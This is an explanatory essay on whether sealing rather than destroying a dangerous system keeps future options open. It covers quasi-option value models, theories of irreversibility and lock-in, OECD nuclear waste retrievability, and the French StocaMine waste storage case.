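# Does Shutting Down or Sealing a System Keep Future Options Open?

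## The choice between running, sealing and destroying a system

A system such as a stock of a lethal virus, a weapons plant or a store of radioactive waste may be dangerous, or some people may think it should not exist. Its controller is the person, company or government that can decide what happens to it. The controller can let the system run, seal it or destroy it. Sealing a system means stopping it and barring access to it without destroying it. If the controller destroys the system, anyone who wants to use it will have to build it again.

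Sealing a system often appeals to people who cannot agree on whether to run or destroy it. Sealing ends the system's immediate use, and its defenders can add that it leaves a successor (any later controller, possibly with other aims or less knowledge) free to decide differently. Economists call the worth of that freedom option value, which Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel define in a 2017 essay on hard-to-reverse decisions as the expected value of having a possible choice available. For example, someone who may never visit Sequoia National Park can still have reason to pay for its upkeep because they might want to go one day.

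Each of the three choices leaves different moves for later.

| State of the system | Moves still open | What no later move recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Seal it, or destroy it | Whatever harm it did while it ran |
| Sealed | Open it, or destroy it | The use that people would have had from it meanwhile |
| Destroyed | Rebuild it, if anyone still can | The original, and anything unique to it |

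Sealing a system leaves its controller free to destroy it later, whereas destroying it rules out sealing it. Schubert and Garfinkel compare such cases to a white cloth, which its owner can dye black at any time but can make white again only with much more work. As long as dye is cheap, the owner of a white cloth has nearly all the options that the owner of a black one has, plus the option of keeping it white. Similarly, a sealed system gives its controller most of the opportunities that destruction would, with the small extra effort of destroying it when the need arises. If the controller also expects to learn something in the meantime, the delay has what economists call quasi-option value.

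The reasoning fails if the controller loses the power to destroy the system, or if somebody else opens it first. Opening the system may also be the hardest of these choices to reverse. For example, once a virus has escaped from an opened store, locking the store again does little to contain it.

### Reversing a decision and retrieving a thing

Planners of deep repositories for nuclear waste have had to define exactly what keeping a choice open means. They intend to put the waste far underground and close the tunnels, and since the late 1970s interest has grown in whether later generations could reverse the decision. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011), from a four-year project with participants from 15 countries, distinguishes two abilities. Reversibility is the ability in principle to go back on decisions made while building and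 filling the repository, by changing direction or restoring the earlier situation. Retrievability is the ability in principle to recover the waste once it is in place.

Reversibility is about whether a decision can be undone, while retrievability is about whether material can be physically recovered, and a society can have one without the other. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency holds that people could still recover waste from a repository long after closure, even with its guardians gone and its containers no longer sound. Doing so would take great resolve, money and technology, expose workers to radiation, and possibly require new plants to handle the recovered waste. It would also need the same public scrutiny and level of authorisation as the original burial. If a society could not pass the law or raise the money, its waste would be retrievable but its decision would be irreversible in practice.

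Conversely, a decision can be reversible even when what it destroyed is irretrievable. Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote a poem mourning the felling of some poplars beside the Thames near Oxford, and he took the loss to be permanent. Westeren (2025) points out in *Preserving value in the face of climate change* that people have replanted the trees twice since. The decision to have no poplars there proved reversible, although nobody retrieved the original trees. A destroyed system is likewise irretrievable by definition, but whether the decision to destroy it is reversible depends on whether anyone can build another and whether the replacement would be adequate.

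Both abilities come in degrees. The Agency asks only that reversal take reasonable effort, and it wants planners to tell the public clearly that flexibility decreases over time. It also treats reversibility as something an institution has to organise. Decision-makers should agree in advance when they will review earlier decisions and what criteria they will use, because a sudden reversal by decree looks arbitrary and causes mistrust. By that standard, a system sealed without a review date or a test for reopening is retrievable at best.

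The Agency's distinction between storage and disposal is relevant to anyone who closes a system and calls the closure provisional. If people have some intention of retrieving the waste, they should store it. Disposal implies no such intention, and retrieval is then at most a contingency. To be licensed, a closed repository must also be passively safe, meaning that its safety does not depend on anyone continuing to guard or maintain the site. The possibility of retrieval cannot count towards meeting this requirement. Planners can make retrieval easier by using tougher containers, choosing backfill that is simpler to dig out, or leaving the galleries open for longer. Safety and the duty to protect nuclear material from theft limit how far they can go, since a tunnel that is easier for its owner to re-enter is usually easier for other people to enter too.

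### Whether every act is irreversible

A sceptic can object that it is confused to sort these choices by whether they can be reversed, since time runs one way and nobody can reverse anything. A controller who seals a plant for five years and then reopens it has lost five years of output for good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) grants the point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* and gives everyday examples: someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back, and a couple who spend July in Greece cannot spend that July anywhere else.

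He replies that irreversibility depends on how one describes the act. If the description is "building this highway in May", the act is irreversible by definition, because nothing else will happen on that land in May. If the description is "having a highway here", the government can undo it by removing the road. The sceptic is right about the narrow description, but that description doesn't help anyone make a decision. Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and the sceptic's objection fits the thermodynamic sense best. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) notes that in thermodynamics, irreversibility is the normal condition of anything on a visible scale. A controller considering destruction is instead worried about whether anyone could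 restore the features of the present situation that matter, and do so soon enough.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility "relative" when it is tied to human concerns in this way, and "categorical" when no return is possible, as with extinction. They found 91 environmental articles that used terms for irreversibility more than in passing, and about three quarters of them did not define the terms.

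Sunstein thinks that environmentalists who warn of irreversible harm have one of two losses in mind. One is a loss of flexibility. Knowledge is poor now and will improve, so it is worth paying something to avoid acts that would keep people from using what they learn later. The other is the loss of something different in kind, with no real substitute. People do not value a species of tiger the way they value money, even if there is a limit to what they would spend to save it. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both ideas to public health and medicine.

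Destroying a system can cause one of the two losses without the other. Scrapping one of several identical plants removes nothing distinctive, but it may reduce flexibility considerably if a replacement takes ten years to build. People might regret destroying the only surviving sample of an organism even if they were sure they would never have a use for it.

In *Irreversible loss* (2022), the political theorist Kai Spiekermann also rejects the charge that the notion is empty, and gives three reasons for trying to avoid some irreversible losses. Keeping options open is prudent under uncertainty, people have reason to care that certain goods survive them, and the living may owe it to later generations to avoid such losses. The word "some" matters because permanence alone does not make a loss grave. Spiekermann's earlier talk, *Irreversible Losses* (2019), compared the loss of the Great Barrier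 Reef with the filling-in of a local pond, which may be just as impossible to bring back, though hardly anyone would call its loss a tragedy. Judging how grave a loss is also requires a view of what later people will value, and nobody today knows which ideas of a good life they will hold. Spiekermann takes this ignorance as a reason for caution, since a permanent loss may remove the options that later generations would have prized.

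That is a real argument for sealing a system rather than destroying it, but Sunstein raises two points against it. First, every option usually carries some irreversible loss. If a power station is closed, the money invested in it can't be recovered, and if it stays open, it may do lasting damage, so a rule against irreversible losses can forbid both. Someone still has to estimate how likely and how large each loss is. Second, flexibility is sometimes bad for the person who has it. Ulysses had good reason to make his crew tie him to the mast before they came within hearing of the Sirens. Sunstein calls the benefit of binding oneself in this way precommitment value. A controller that expects future pressure, or doubts its own resolve, may prefer destruction precisely because it can't be undone.

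### What it costs to go back, and who pays

Schubert and Garfinkel define the reversibility of a decision to move from state A to state B as 1/C, where C is the direct cost of returning to A. Direct cost covers only the work of returning. If developers had built on Sequoia National Park, the direct cost of restoring it would include demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost when the businesses had to leave. If returning is impossible, C is infinite and reversibility is zero.

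For a sealed system, C is the cost of the inspection, repairs, trained staff and new permits needed to get it running again. For a destroyed system, it is the cost of rebuilding. In both cases C changes over time, usually rising as equipment decays and people forget, though a later invention can lower it. C also depends on who controls the system. The engineers who closed a plant last spring might restart it in a month, while a successor with the same plant and none of the engineers might need years. Similarly, the Nuclear Energy Agency promises only that retrieval will be feasible for a future society that is both able and willing to carry it out. Calling a closure reversible therefore leaves out most of the information unless one also says who could reverse it and when.

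Schubert and Garfinkel observe that a low C has no value to a controller who is certain of the right choice, or to one who will never learn anything more. It is valuable when people are unsure now and can expect to be more certain later.

Schubert and Garfinkel also consider a group that has a recurring opportunity to take a hard-to-reverse step. If the chance of its doing so in any period never falls below some fixed minimum, however small, the group will almost certainly take the step if it lasts long enough. They had social movements in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to a vault, which should trouble anyone who relies on a seal. If the yearly chance of opening is at least p, the chance that the vault is still closed after n years is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, that limit is about 37 per cent after one century and 5 per cent after three.

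The argument depends on the yearly chance of opening staying above a fixed minimum. If a system becomes harder to open each year, that chance may fall towards zero quickly enough that the system stays sealed for good. Each controller could also choose to destroy the system. Suppose that each year brings a chance a of an irreversible opening and a separate chance b of destruction, and that both stay constant. Then the probability that the system is eventually opened rather than destroyed is a/(a + b). If opening is twice as likely as destruction in any given year, this probability is two in three. On these assumptions, sealing the system postpones the choice between opening and destroying it, and leaves that choice to people whom the first controller did not pick.

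The number of people who can open a sealed system also matters. Schubert and Garfinkel cite the unilateralist's curse, an idea from Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When any one member of a group can act for all, a larger group makes it more likely that someone will act, whether or not the act is wise. If several people can each open a sealed system, the first to do so takes away the others' option of keeping it closed.

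### How each choice can become permanent

A state of affairs can last even when people have the means to end it. This is called lock-in. Formation Research, an organisation that studies the subject, follows the researcher Lukas Finnveden in calling a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Others define the word more narrowly. The philosopher William MacAskill uses it only for an ideology or value system that takes control of part or all of the world and persists, and the physicist Jess Riedel only for the stable values of an artificial intelligence that has become the single highest authority. Under the broad definition, even the Great Wall of China is a lock-in. A lock-in may be good, bad or of no interest, and people may cause it deliberately or by accident.

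Irreversibility describes how hard it would be to undo a choice, whereas lock-in is a prediction that the choice will persist. For example, a typist can switch from QWERTY to another keyboard layout with modest effort, yet QWERTY remains in use.

Opening a sealed system can cause lock-in if its contents spread too far to be recalled, or if they give their holder a power that nobody else can take away. Destroying the system can cause lock-in by making its absence permanent, especially if the knowledge of how to build it is also lost. Leaving it closed can cause lock-in too, but people overlook this because it requires no decision. Over time, people lose the relevant skills, laws become harder to change, and other arrangements develop in its absence.

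A measure meant to protect people can also reduce the options of later generations. In *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, Doorn (2025) considers a proposal to dam the North Sea from France to England and from Scotland to Norway. The dams would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas and turn the water behind them into a freshwater lake. Doorn is less concerned about permanent effects that people can compensate for, or that create new opportunities, than about those that only leave fewer possibilities. Later generations may not even notice the loss. If the dams ended the great bird migrations over north-western Europe, people who had never seen them might not want them back. Similarly, people might not ask for a useful system that had been closed for eighty years, but that would be poor evidence that closing it was right.

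Two different successors might find the vault in that eightieth year. One would use the contents well but has lost the manuals. The other has the manuals but wants the contents for exactly the purpose that led the first controller to seal the vault, so the first controller would see that successor's ability to open it as a danger. Whether a seal keeps options open therefore depends on whose options are meant, for how long, and who must be kept out.

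## What a closed system is worth if more will be learned

The value of sealing a system is easiest to calculate when one controller decides now, learns something, and decides again later. Economists first made this calculation for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that planners can develop at any time but never restore. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year and called its result the irreversibility effect. If nobody can undo an act and better information is coming, the case for acting at once is weaker than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests.

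### What news is worth to someone who has waited

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive the result in a model with two periods. A planner decides now whether to develop all of the tract or none of it. She knows the first-period benefits, which are P₁ if she preserves the land and D₁ if she develops it. The second-period benefits, P₂ and D₂, are uncertain, because nobody knows yet whether some plant growing there has a medical use. Land that she develops now stays developed, so developing at once is worth

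D₁ + E[D₂]

where E[ ] is the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose she preserves the land instead, but will learn nothing before the second period. She can still develop it then, but she has to pick whichever use looks better on average, and her plan is worth

P₁ + max(E[P₂], E[D₂]).

If she will learn the true benefits first, she can pick the better use in whichever case turns out to be real. Her plan is then worth

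P₁ + E[max(P₂, D₂)].

The quasi-option value (QOV) is the difference between these last two amounts:

QOV = E[max(P₂, D₂)] − max(E[P₂], E[D₂]).

The value of being able to choose after learning more cannot be negative. In every possible case, the better of the two uses is at least as good as either use, so the average of the better uses is at least as high as the average for either use alone. The value is zero if the same use is at least as good as the other in every case, because then the planner would have no reason to change her choice, whatever she learned.

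Quasi-option value does not require the planner to dislike risk. An older idea, also called option value, concerns what a possible visitor to Sequoia National Park would pay for its upkeep. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that this older value does depend on risk aversion and can be negative.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate their formula with a perennial wild relative of corn from the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico, which breeders hoped to use to produce a cheaper crop. They use simplified estimates of supply and demand for American corn and invent the probabilities, giving preservation of the habitat a 25 per cent chance of yielding any future benefit and development a 90 per cent chance. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development, yet the quasi-option value is $0.328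 billion. A planner should therefore develop the habitat at once only if doing so brings at least $0.328 billion more in the present period than preserving it would. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop it for any present gain.

The proof is simplest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

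### The same calculation for a sealed system

In an invented example, a system's controller thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the system is beneficial and a 0.6 chance that it is harmful. Opening it is worth 100 if it is beneficial and −100 if it is harmful. Keeping it sealed until the controller learns which it is costs 5 in upkeep.

| Choice now | If the system is beneficial (0.4) | If it is harmful (0.6) | Expected worth |
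|---|---|---|---|
| Open it | 100 | −100 | −20 |
| Destroy it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seal it, learn the truth, then open or destroy it | 95 | −5 | 35 |
| Seal it, learn nothing, then destroy it | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Before upkeep, sealing the system and learning the truth is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. A controller that seals it and learns nothing faces the same choice later as today, between −20 from opening and 0 from destroying, so that later choice is worth 0. The quasi-option value is the difference, 40, and subtracting upkeep leaves 35. The controller should therefore wait if it can learn by waiting, even though destroying the system would be better than opening it today.

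If p is the chance that the system is beneficial, sealing is worth 100p − 5, opening now is worth 200p − 100, and destroying is worth 0. Sealing is therefore the best choice whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.95. Even a controller who was 90 per cent sure that the system was harmful would do better to seal it than to destroy it.

The range is so wide because learning in this example is certain, complete and cheap. If an inquiry had only a one-in-four chance of finding the answer, the 40 would shrink to 10. Below one in eight, the expected gain wouldn't cover the upkeep.

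### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approach the subject from finance. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), they ask how much an investor gains from being able to invest now or later rather than now or never. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Option value* retells their example of a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

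Building today is worth $600 on average. If the firm waits a year, it loses the first sale but can choose to build only if the price has risen. That plan is worth $773 in today's money. The $173 difference is the value of being free to wait, or the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense.

The quasi-option value of the same factory is higher, at about $227. This is what learning the new price is worth to a firm that has already waited a year. Without seeing the price, that firm would still build, and its plan would be worth $545. Seeing the price raises that to $773. But the delay itself costs the firm about $55, because building immediately would have been worth $600. Subtracting that cost from the $227 gives the $173 again, apart from rounding.

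Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning given that the decision-maker has postponed, from Dixit and Pindyck's value, which is the net value of postponing given that the decision-maker will learn. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two differ, contrary to Fisher's earlier argument that they were formally equivalent.

The difference matters because a positive quasi-option value doesn't show that waiting is right. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Someone who has put the project off always gains from learning which return it will bring, so the quasi-option value is positive. Yet if a benefit in the next period is worth less than two thirds of the same benefit today, the investor should go ahead immediately. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then zero, because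 it is positive only when waiting is better than acting now.

In the sealed-system example, both values are 40 before upkeep. A controller who could not wait, or who waited and learned nothing, would destroy the system, and that choice is worth 0.

Readers cannot tell from the name alone which value an author has calculated. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, developing now or preserving for ever. This is essentially Dixit and Pindyck's measure. Anyone who puts a number on the option value of a sealed system needs to say whether they are comparing it with opening the system now, destroying it now, or sealing it and learning nothing.

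### Why an owner keeps paying for a closed mine

So far the controller has had only one chance to reconsider. In *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, Brennan and Schwartz (1985) modelled a mine that can be open, closed or abandoned, and whose owner can reconsider repeatedly as the price of copper changes. *The Valuation of Multidimensional American Real Options using Computer-based Simulation*, by Cortazar, Gravet and Urzua, sets out the costs. An open mine produces copper at a constant rate and earns the market price less production costs and taxes. Closing it costs a fixed sum, k₁. While closed, it earns nothing and costs M a year to maintain. Reopening it costs another fixed sum, k₂. The owner abandons the mine when its value reaches zero.

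Under the best policy, the owner closes an open mine when copper falls to one price, reopens a closed mine only at a higher price, and abandons a closed mine at a third price, the lowest of the three. Between the closing and reopening prices, she leaves the mine as it is. She may keep an open mine running at a loss for a while, because she would have to pay both k₁ and k₂ if she closed it and the price soon recovered. For the same reason, she may keep a closed mine shut for a while after the price rises above its running costs. At the same copper price, one owner can therefore be right to keep her mine open and another to keep an identical mine closed. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

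A closed mine loses M every year, but abandoning it may still be a mistake. To see why, take a much simpler invented mine. The owner pays upkeep of 1 at the start of each year. There is a 10 per cent chance that the price recovers by the end of the year, in which case she can pay 10 to reopen a mine that is then worth 40. Otherwise she faces the same choice again. With interest at 5 per cent, the worth of the closed mine, W, satisfies

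W = −1 + (0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × W) / 1.05

which gives W = 13. There is about a 35 per cent chance that the price still won't have recovered after ten years. The owner will then have paid ten years of upkeep for nothing, yet the closed mine will still be worth 13, because she can't get those payments back and her prospects are the same as on the first day. She should abandon the mine only if the yearly chance of recovery falls below 3.5 per cent.

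A long and expensive closure may therefore reflect good judgement, or it may reflect an owner who couldn't bear to write off the mine. One test of the theory on real mines, *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, examined investment in capacity rather than closure. It compared Canadian copper mines' investment decisions with the price at which the theory implies they should invest. The model satisfactorily explained both the size and the timing of the investments.

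A dangerous system differs from a copper mine in two ways that affect the calculation. An owner who regrets reopening a mine can close it again for k₁, but nobody can recall a virus that has escaped. The owner can also abandon a worthless mine at no cost in this model, whereas the controller of a plant full of poison can't safely do that, and destroying the plant may be expensive. If destruction costs 60 and upkeep costs 1 a year, then at 5 per cent interest, upkeep for ever costs about 20 in today's money. Keeping the plant sealed would therefore save money even if nobody would ever want to use it, so the saving doesn't come from keeping options open.

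### When waiting is worth nothing

In the simplest case, quasi-option value is zero because the controller learns nothing relevant to the decision. In the sealed-system example, the controller would then have given up 5 only to face the same choice again. News that doesn't change which choice is better also has no value here.

Sometimes people can learn what they need to know only by running the system. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed what they call independent learning, meaning that information arrives with time whether or not the planner develops the land. In their 1989 paper they defend this assumption for wild land, because people learn what a species is worth by studying it, not by building on its habitat. The assumption is much less safe for machinery. If engineers can learn how a plant behaves at full power only by running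 it at full power, they may know no more about that after thirty years of closure than they did at the start.

Michael Aird's *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) suggests piloting a version of a risky action that is less dangerous or easier to reverse. A small trial like this may help a controller, but only if it cannot itself cause the harm that led to the closure.

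Independent learning can also weaken the case for sealing. If the controller will learn whether the system is beneficial even if it no longer exists, they could destroy it now and rebuild it if it proves beneficial. The example gave destruction a worth of 0, which assumes that rebuilding is impossible or too expensive. If rebuilding cost only 10, this plan would be worth 0.4 × 90 = 36, slightly more than the 35 from sealing. Sealing is better only if rebuilding costs more than 12.5.

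Aird mainly objects that people who argue for preserving option value often treat an option as if it keeps its full value until they use it. Delaying a good action usually reduces its total benefit, and can mean missing the only period when it was possible. A sealed store of fuel may still be in perfect condition after people have stopped making engines that burn it. In the example, if the benefit of opening had shrunk from 100 to 12.5 by the time the truth was known, the expected gain would only just cover the upkeep.

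According to MichaelA, delay can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action itself to become more beneficial. He thinks the first condition usually holds to some degree, but the second probably fails more often than it holds. The second condition qualifies Fisher's claim that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. A mine owner who knew for certain that copper would double in price next year could have good reason to wait, even though she had nothing to learn.

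Upkeep can also consume the gain. If the sealed system costs 5 a year to maintain and the answer takes ten years, the controller will pay 50, ignoring interest, for a choice worth 40. A subtler problem arises if the forecast is always that the answer is four years away. Four more years cost 20, which is less than 40, and the money already spent can't be recovered. Each decision to continue is therefore sensible if the forecast is made in good faith, but a series of such decisions can cost far more than the choice is worth. The controller has to ask whether a four-year forecast is still believable after the earlier ones have failed.

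Waiting can also cause damage. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should delay action on global warming until the science improves. As with Sunstein's power station, either choice can cause an irreversible loss, and the damage from warming grows while governments wait. Likewise, the controller of a sealed system has to take into account any harm the contents may do in storage.

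Finally, knowledge is useless if nobody can act on it. If the law forbids opening the system by the time a favorable answer arrives, or nobody left has the skill to open it, the controller will have paid for upkeep without keeping a usable option.

There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice, and the findings differ. In work described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified conserving more of them, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, either at once or after a year in which they could learn more. The compensation that respondents implicitly required for committing early was more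 than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay for options to improve the lake. A survey that small can't settle how much people value the chance to learn, and neither study gives a figure that could be applied to a sealed weapons plant.

### Who makes the later choice

In each of these calculations, the decision-maker takes the better of two options once the facts are known. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner who preserves the land also decides later what to do with it, still wants the same things, and interprets the new information correctly. The sealed-system example contains the same assumption. The figure of 40 is the value the first controller places on a choice that someone else may make, assuming that this person will differ from the first controller only in having more information.

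This simplification is reasonable for one company that closes a copper mine for a few years, but much harder to defend for a seal that has to outlast several governments. The proof that waiting for news cannot hurt, apart from upkeep, assumes that the later controller will choose the better option by the first controller's standards. If a successor misjudged the evidence or had other aims, and so opened the system regardless of its nature, sealing it would be worth −25 after upkeep, and the first controller would have done better to destroy it. The calculation also assumes that a good chooser will be in charge when the answer comes, but if the future has gone badly, there may be nobody both willing and able to use the option well.

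## How a closed system becomes impossible to reopen

Reopening a closed site tends to cost more the longer it has been closed, and sometimes it becomes impossible at any price. The option to reopen can be lost this way without anyone deciding to give it up. Brennan and Schwartz's model of a mine doesn't include this change, because it assumes that reopening costs the same however long the mine has been closed.

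Metal keeps rusting and rock keeps shifting after a site closes. Repairs slow the decay, but a closed site earns nothing, so its upkeep is easy to cut, and missing one year of repairs seldom does visible harm. Meanwhile, the people who knew the site retire. The records they leave may be complete but wrong, for example if the labels on stored drums never matched the contents. The owner may go bankrupt, or a government may spend the money set aside for the site on something else. The site also becomes more dangerous to enter as it decays, so a manager with enough money and a trained crew may still be unable to justify sending them in.

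These losses compound because reopening a system requires several things at once. Suppose it requires a sound structure, a skilled crew, accurate records, money and a permit, and that each has a 98 per cent chance of lasting through any given year. Each then has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. If they fail independently, the chance that all five last that long is only about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and real losses are rarely independent and not always permanent. One budget often pays for both the crew and the repairs, so they tend to disappear together. Whoever controls the system can also train a new crew if they have enough money.

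Lost time is hard to make up. If emptying an underground store takes eight years and its tunnels will be unsafe in ten, the controller has two years to decide. The last safe starting date passes without any visible sign, because the tunnels are still open and people still walk through them. Decay also makes the job longer, since crews have to prop up roofs and repack broken containers, so the last safe starting date becomes even earlier.

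### The retrievability scale

Much of the difficulty of reopening a nuclear waste repository is deliberate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) describes a six-stage scale, the R-scale, which planners have used to explain to the public how retrieval changes as a repository fills up and closes. The first two columns below follow the scale, and the third explains what each stage means for a crew retrieving the waste.

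| Stage | Where the waste is | What a crew would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before disposal | Collect it |
| 2 | In a disposal cell underground | Bring it back through open tunnels |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Break the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed zone, with the access gallery filled or plugged | Clear the gallery, then break the seal |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Regain access from the surface, then clear the galleries and seals |
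| 6 | In the same repository in the distant future, as the packages slowly degrade | Dig out waste whose containers may have failed |

At the first stage, safety depends heavily on active controls such as guards, inspections and repairs. At each later stage, it depends less on these and more on the passive barriers of rock, backfill and seals, while retrieval becomes harder and more expensive. The balance between active and passive safety depends on the design. In an operating repository, some packages may be in sealed cells while others are still at the surface.

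Even at the sixth stage, the waste should be confined to a small volume, which helps with retrieval, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says research may make retrieval easier. But the scale describes what people could do in principle. Some national programmes require retrievability before closure so that the site can operate safely, but even they don't require anyone to demonstrate a retrieval. The Agency found no programme that requires retrievability after closure as a basic safety feature.

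The scale is also based on the assumption that someone carries out the active controls in the early stages. If those controls stop, waste in an open cell can become irretrievable before anyone seals the cell. The controller has then lost the easy retrieval of the second stage and still lacks the passive safety of the fifth.

### Easy to reopen or safe if forgotten

An open tunnel gives crews access but also lets in water, and someone has to support its roof, ventilate it and keep the hoists running. If that work stops, the tunnel becomes a weakness. A tunnel filled with backfill and concrete doesn't need this upkeep, but crews would have to dig through it to reach what is behind it.

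Successors who are rich and well organised would gain from an open tunnel, but those who have forgotten the store or can't afford to look after it would be safer if the tunnel were filled with concrete. The designer has to plan for both. Suppose, in an invented example, that there is a 10 per cent chance that later people will want the contents back, and that open tunnels would save them 200. There is also a 20 per cent chance that upkeep will lapse, which would cause damage of 150 with the tunnels open but only 10 with them sealed. Leaving the tunnels open then brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 200 = 20 and an expected extra loss of 0.2 × (150 − 10) = 28, so sealing them is better. If the chance of a lapse were 10 per cent, the expected extra loss would be only 14, and leaving them open would be better as long as upkeep cost less than 6. The choice therefore depends on how long institutions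 will keep working, which engineers can't measure.

One compromise is to leave the tunnels open for a fixed period and then seal them. This keeps retrieval easy during the years when the organisation that built the store probably still exists. But sealing a deep store properly is a large job that needs sound shafts, a trained crew and money. If upkeep lapses during the waiting period, a successor organisation may be unable either to empty the store or to seal it well.

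### StocaMine

In February 1997 the prefect of Haut-Rhin, who represents the French state there, authorised a company called Stocamine to store hazardous but non-radioactive industrial waste in salt cavities about 550 metres beneath the Alsatian town of Wittelsheim. The permit covered up to 320,000 tonnes for thirty years and required the company to keep the storage reversible.

About 44,000 tonnes of waste arrived between 1999 and 2002, according to a press release from the local administrative court, the Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg. On 10 September 2002 a fire broke out in storage block 15, and deliveries ended. Most of the waste stayed where it was for more than a decade. Between 2014 and 2017, crews removed part of it without a major incident, working under sagging roofs and handling bags that had deteriorated or been crushed. They mainly targeted waste containing mercury. By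 2021 the planned removal of that waste was 95 per cent complete, according to the regional appeal court, the Cour administrative d'appel de Nancy (2021).

In January 2015 StocaMine's successor company, Mines de potasse d'Alsace (MDPA), applied to leave the remaining waste underground permanently. French law normally allows underground storage of hazardous products only for a limited time and requires their removal when the permit expires. But once a store has operated for at least 25 years, or has received no waste for at least one year, the state may extend its permit indefinitely. The applicant must first submit an environmental assessment that sets out the alternatives. The fire had ended deliveries, which made StocaMine eligible for permanent storage long before its thirty-year permit expired.

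The prefect granted the extension in March 2017. Local authorities and the association Alsace Nature challenged it and lost in Strasbourg in June 2019. They won on appeal in October 2021, when the Nancy court annulled the permit, partly because the long-term funding was not guaranteed. On 28 September 2023 the prefect issued a second unlimited permit. Judges in Strasbourg suspended it that November, but France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, lifted the suspension on 16 February 2024. It considered the sealing work urgent, according to a summary of the ruling by the environmental group Notre Affaire à Tous (2024).

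The tunnels kept closing in while the parties argued, because salt flows slowly under pressure. Experts expected this to become critical from 2027. The shafts were also ageing, and the government warned in a reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, that using the machinery in one shaft well beyond 2027 would put staff at considerable risk.

A budget amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale cites an estimate that removing as much waste as possible would take 8.4 years and cost about €456 million, including upkeep, disposal elsewhere and a final sealing of the site. To finish by the end of 2027, the work would have had to begin around August 2019, two months after the opponents lost their first case. By the time they won in Nancy, that date was two years past, although there might still have been time for a smaller removal.

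### What the Strasbourg court decided

The second permit led to three new claims, from Alsace Nature, other associations, residents, two communes and the European Collectivity of Alsace, the local authority for all of Alsace. Alsace Nature and the residents alleged that nobody had maintained the mine properly from 1999 to 2014 or after 2017, and that the authorities had kept this from the public. They blamed the damage entirely on this neglect. They also disputed the 2027 deadline and argued that the earlier removal had shown crews could do the work safely. MDPA replied that the damage came from the natural movement of the salt.

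The Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg (2025) rejected all three claims on 17 June, but found that the evidence did not show that the operator, Stocamine, had regularly and satisfactorily done the work needed to keep the storage reversible, as its permit required. The judges called this regrettable and referred to proven failings by those in charge of the waste and the mine. They did not decide whether those failings or the salt had caused the damage, holding that the cause was irrelevant because they had to judge the permit by the mine's present condition.

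The court relied on a series of expert reports to decide whether removal was still possible. Studies in 2018 and 2020 had concluded that it was, but the 2018 plans depended on a quick start. The French geological survey inspected the site in February 2023 and found that there was no longer enough time to carry out these plans. Two months later, engineers reported that the cast-iron lining of the Joseph shaft, which leads to the storage blocks, was badly corroded and that workers would have to fill in the shaft within five years. Repairs would not solve the problem, because the mine needs two ways in to be safe. Closing one for repairs would stop maintenance in the tunnels, and miners could not return safely afterwards.

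The 2020 study had left one removal plan theoretically possible. Together with the earlier removal, the plan would have taken out 99.5 per cent of the mercury and 99.9 per cent of the arsenic, but only 56.9 per cent of the cadmium. It depended on no rock falling, the crews managing a very large number of packages, and nothing else going wrong. The court thought these conditions ruled the plan out. It also rejected the suggestion that robots could do the work, because existing machines could help with monitoring and exploration but not with a complex removal.

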